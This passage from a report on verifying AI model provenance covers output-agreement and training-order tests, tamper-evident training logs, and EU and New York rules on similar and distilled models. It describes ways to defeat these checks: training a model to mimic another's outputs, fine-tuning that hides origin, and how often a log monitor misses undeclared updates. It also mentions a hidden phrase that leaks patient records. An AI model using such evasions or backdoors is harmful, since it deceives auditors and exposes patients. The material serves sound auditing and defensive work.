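If the supplier has fine-tuned the model, hashes can't connect it to the original. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that needs only the models' outputs. Fine-tuning usually leaves most of a model's predictions unchanged, so the test checks whether the model agrees with its supposed parent unusually often.

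The tester draws a set of short random prompts and gives each one to the suspected parent, the model in question and several unrelated control models. She avoids prompts like "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue in the same way. For each prompt she records only the token that each model considers most likely, and then calculates

μ = (prompts on which the model and its suspected parent choose the same token) / (all prompts).

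The tester calculates the same share for each control model. Any two competent models will agree fairly often, so μ alone is weak evidence that one derives from the other. She concludes that the model derives from the suspected parent only if μ exceeds every control's share by more than chance would explain, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Suppose the model agrees with its suspected parent on 58% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 55%. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, which is too often to conclude anything under the usual 5% standard. With 3,000 prompts, the same gap would arise about 1% of the time. The tester would then name the suspect as the parent if the other controls were far enough behind.

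Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections of popular public models, one of models with 1 to 4 billion weights and one of smaller models. In the table, precision is the share of the test's findings of descent that were correct, and recall is the share of real descendants that it detected.

| Prompts | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
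|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Testing with more prompts identifies more descendants but also produces more false claims of descent, which is unusual for a statistical test. The example above suggests why. With enough prompts, even a small excess of agreement becomes statistically significant, and it can have causes other than descent, such as similar training data.

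The choice of controls matters a great deal. With only four controls, chosen at random, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which were more varied. A hospital would need other medical models as controls, since general-purpose ones would make any two medical models look related. Nikolić and colleagues warn that two diagnostic models could give very similar answers even if different teams built them independently.

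The test can also mistake a separate training run for a descendant. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, measured how often other models agreed with a Pythia model of 1.4 billion weights. Unrelated models agreed with it on 49% to 65% of prompts, and two fine-tuned versions of it agreed on 82% and 77%. A separate Pythia run, trained on the same data with duplicates removed, agreed on 80%, so it looks more closely related than the second fine-tuned version does. The test would count this independent run as a descendant, with a p-value of about 0.00001.

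The prompts in this comparison came from text that the models had probably trained on, so the error may be less common with random prompts. But this error matters most for the laboratory that lost its files. An evaluator could mistake its replacement for a fine-tuned copy because the replacement would probably agree with the original on most ordinary tokens, even though separate runs can fail on quite different jailbreaks. Matching models by those failures, as in the previous section, distinguished separate runs much better.

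### Training order as a signature

Kuditipudi and colleagues propose a test that avoids this mistake. Language models memorise some of their training data, but later training weakens the traces of earlier training. A finished model therefore tends to give slightly higher probabilities to passages from late in its training. Developers usually shuffle their data at random, so the order of the passages is distinctive enough to identify the run.

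To use the test, a developer takes a sample of passages from its training data and notes each one's position, t, in the training order. It then obtains the probability that the suspect model gives to each passage, x. Some passages are easy for any model to predict, so the developer divides this by the probability from a reference model that it knows to be independent. The test statistic is

ρ = rank correlation between log[p_suspect(x) / p_reference(x)] and t.

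If the suspect has no connection with the run, any correlation must come from chance, because the shuffle was random. This holds even if the suspect trained on exactly the same passages in a different order. Statisticians also know how large a chance correlation is likely to be. For n passages, they calculate

t-statistic = ρ × √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²)).

The correlations in real descendants are only about 0.001 to 0.1, so the developer needs many passages to detect them. With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 passages give a t-statistic of 1, which chance alone would exceed about 16% of the time. A million passages give a t-statistic of 10, which chance would exceed less than once in 10²² tries.

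The researchers tested 41 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, and the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. For models that had trained on neither of two Pythia data orders, every p-value was above 0.1. A separate training run of a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model on nearly the same data also showed almost no correlation, so the test can distinguish two training runs that use similar recipes.

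It also exposed a mistake in the public training record of a 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model that researchers often use. The documentation lists training data without duplicates, but the model's probabilities matched the order of the data *with* duplicates, at a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, so the documentation is almost certainly wrong. The mistake seems to have been unintentional, but an evaluator who relied on the record would have been wrong about what the model was trained on.

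Normally only the developer knows the training order, which is the main obstacle to using the test. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers disclose part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. Access to the suspect model is less of a problem, because the test still worked on an OLMo model when they sampled a single token after each of 3 million passages and ignored the model's probabilities. They estimated that testing one of OpenAI's smaller commercial models would cost about $180 at 2025 prices.

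### What a match or a failed match leaves open

A match with the training order shows that the suspect model is somehow connected to that order, but not necessarily that it inherited the weights. The same-seed reruns in the previous section were trained on the same data in the same order, so the palimpsest test should link them to the original as strongly as it links a real copy, even though they failed on different jailbreaks.

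Real descent doesn't guarantee similar behaviour either. A model that stops refusing harmful requests after someone rounds its weights is still a descendant of the original. A provenance test would help a hospital decide which old test results to look at, but not whether those results still held.

A test that finds no connection between two models doesn't prove they are independent. When Kuditipudi and colleagues tested one fine-tuned Pythia model against the relevant training orders, the lowest p-value was 0.027. Correcting for three attempts raises it to about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the test missed a known descendant. In three of the weakest results, fine-tuning had made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Someone can therefore hide a model's origin, but may have to damage the model to do it.

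Both groups designed their tests mainly to catch people who deny having used a model, for example to avoid its licence. The hospital has the opposite worry, that a supplier might falsely claim descent to benefit from a laboratory's good test results. Nikolić and colleagues assume nobody is trying to defeat their test. A dishonest supplier could train an unrelated model to copy a well-known one's next tokens until it passed. Faking a match with the training order would be harder without knowing the order.

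We can learn little about distilled students from either set of error rates, since both studies concentrated on models that started from the original's weights. But Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to identify the model that produced a piece of text, and a laboratory could apply this to a student's training set. In one version, they counted how often short sequences in the text also appeared in each part of the training data. This version needed about 6 million tokens to reach a typical p-value of 0.002.

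Another version needed far less text. The researchers repeated the last 2% of a model's training several times with the data reshuffled, then checked whether the text was more probable under the original model than under these near-copies. With models of only 3 million weights, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. The company's million answers would be plenty for either method. Even if a match confirmed which model was the teacher, the company would still have to test what the student had learned.

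### Training records that outsiders can check

Origin tests reveal little about what happened during training, so an outsider normally has to trust the developer's records for that. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes reporting a hash of the final model from proving that a particular training process took place, which is much harder.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every update to the weights. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the weights before and after the update, a fingerprint of the training software's running averages, and a hash of the data. The system signs each entry and links it to the one before, so nobody can rewrite an early entry without breaking the chain. It also repeats about 1% of updates, chosen at random, and checks that the declared procedure turns the recorded starting weights into the recorded result.

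Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the system first multiplies each grid of weights by a fixed, smaller grid and hashes the product. Liu and Sharma prove that any alteration that leaves this product the same must change many weights, so tampering with only a few will change the fingerprint.

If the system checks each update with probability 0.01, the chance that k undeclared updates all escape is

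(1 − 0.01)ᵏ.

The system misses a single undeclared update 99% of the time, every one of 100 updates 37% of the time, and every one of 500 updates only 0.7% of the time. It is therefore much better at detecting sustained tampering than a single bad step. Liu and Sharma argue that this is enough in practice, because their tests detected nearly all attacks that used as much undeclared data as earlier studies had found necessary to corrupt a model.

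For a model with 2 billion weights, the system added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory. Earlier methods that prove every step cryptographically are far slower. Liu and Sharma cite one that takes up to a second per update for a model with only 10 million weights, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes such proofs as still early prototypes. These methods could eventually give outsiders a way to ask questions about training as well as a record of it. In ZkAudit, which the survey describes, the developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then request calculations on the committed material, such as a count of the practice tasks that rewarded a model for guessing passwords.

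Liu and Sharma's faster system also assumes that the developer cannot alter or imitate a disguised program that signs the records. The developer has full control of its own computers, and it would have a strong reason to try if billions of dollars depended on a clean record. Nobody has yet shown that the system works for the largest commercial models.

Even a perfect training record would show only how a developer trained a model. Two models trained with the same recorded data and settings can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks, so the record could not replace tests of the finished model.

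### Europe's rule for similar models

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* has a rule about when a developer can use one model's assessment for another. The chapter is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers only the most advanced general-purpose models, and the experts who led the drafting expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The laboratory in the example might be one of them, but the hospital would not.

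A developer begins with a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

1. The developer has completed a full risk assessment of the model and found the risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report. A model that was already on the market when the chapter appeared is exempt from this condition.
2. The developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The chapter takes this for granted if the developer built the model itself or has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
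3. There is no other good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

Another model can then count as "similarly safe or safer" if it also meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible differences and small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
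3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

The developer makes this comparison separately for each kind of risk. A model could count as similarly safe on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks. If the developer is uncertain because of measurement errors or missing information about the reference model, it must include "a sufficiently wide safety margin", but the chapter does not specify how wide.

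The developer of a model with this status does not have to arrange independent outside evaluations of the risk in question or give outside researchers free access to study it. If the status covers every identified risk, the developer can also skip the report updates that its most capable models otherwise need every six months. The developer must still evaluate the new model itself and justify the comparison in a report to the AI Office.

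The conditions concern what the two models can do, what they tend to do and how the developer restrains them, so a model could qualify without being descended from the reference model or sharing an ancestor with it. If the laboratory found a duplicate of its own model that had arisen by chance, and confirmed that the weights matched, the duplicate could qualify as easily as a deliberate copy, even though nobody had trained it.

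### The copy, the student and the repeated run

An exact copy of a model, with the same software, tools and safeguards, should easily meet the requirements for using evidence about the original. It may not need to meet them, since it is arguably the same model. But the chapter counts systems that differ in fine-tuning, tools or safeguards as different versions, and in comparisons "model" means a single version. A developer therefore can't test a well-protected version and apply the result to another just because they share weights.

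For example, Anthropic's Fable could plausibly count as similarly safe when compared with Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. Using Fable as the reference for Mythos would be much harder to justify, because the safeguards Mythos lacks are a known difference that could raise its risk.

A distilled student will usually pass the ability tests, because students tend to be weaker than their teachers. The condition about tendencies is harder to meet. Several of the students described earlier became less safe through distillation, even with a safe teacher. A developer who knows of such results can reasonably foresee that its own student might refuse less, and should measure this before claiming the exemption. Whether weaker refusals materially raise a risk also depends on what the student can do, since a student that knows nothing useful about making weapons does little harm by agreeing to discuss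 them.

If the company that trained its model on a million answers got them from another firm's closed model, it has neither that model's weights nor most of the information needed to assess it. The company therefore probably couldn't use the closed model as a reference model.

The retrained model could easily fail the rule even if it were exactly as capable as the original, because chance would put it slightly ahead on about half the ability tests. With six independent tests, it would score no higher on all six only about once in 64 attempts. The allowance for negligible differences makes the rule easier to meet, but the safety margin presumably makes it harder, since a developer with noisy measurements would want the new model to score clearly lower. A weaker student model could therefore qualify more easily than the retrained model, which resembles the original much more closely.

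The ability tests also don't measure how a second run will respond to jailbreaks, and its failure rate can differ from the first run's by several percentage points. A developer could base its safety margin on this kind of variation. If it would accept a failure rate of up to 55%, a rate of 50% for the original would be too close to that limit, and it would have to test the replacement directly.

The weakest part of the rule is its reliance on differences the developer already knows about. A developer that looks less carefully will know of fewer differences, and the exemption removes the outside evaluators who might have found the rest. The developer must still evaluate the new model internally and consider what is reasonably foreseeable, which limits this problem, but both requirements depend on the developer's own diligence.

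### When a reference model turns out to be unsafe

A reference model can lose its status, for example if researchers discover that its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference for each model that relied on it or complete all the work skipped for those models. The rule does not require the developer to withdraw the models in the meantime, though other parts of the chapter might if the models' own risks prove unacceptable.

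Six months is a reasonable time to arrange new evaluations, but much too long to wait before acting on a flaw the models are likely to share. If the laboratory finds a hidden phrase that makes the original disclose patient records, every exact copy has the same flaw, and hospitals need to know that day. A student or a retrained model may not have it, but the laboratory could try the phrase on each within hours.

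### Distilled models under New York's law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its original version, signed in December 2025, covered some models because of the models they came from. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it applied to "frontier models" that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. It also applied to any model that a developer had distilled from one of these, if the distilled model's computing cost more than $5 million.

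An amendment in March 2026 removed the clause on distillation, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps only the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which closely matches California's definition. A distilled model is therefore covered only if its own training passes the threshold. If a teacher model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and its student took 10²⁴, the law would cover only the teacher, however closely their answers matched.

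Fine-tuned copies are different. The law adds the computing used for later changes to the computing used for the original training, so a fine-tuned frontier model is still a frontier model. But the law's duties fall on developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, enough computing to train a frontier model, so a hospital that adapts one to its own letters would probably not have those duties. Cooley still advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

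Repeating a frontier model's training run would pass the threshold by itself. The developer would have to publish a new transparency report before or when it released the resulting model. If the developer earned more than $500 million in the previous year, the report would also have to summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks. The same duties apply to a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, and each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides which changes are substantial.

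New York's definition depends on how a developer trained a model, while the EU's conditions for similar models depend on the model's current properties. The difference matters most for distilled models. A company could distil a frontier model's skill at finding software flaws into a much smaller model and release it in New York without publishing a report under this law, even if the smaller model kept the skill but no longer refused the requests that the frontier model refuses.
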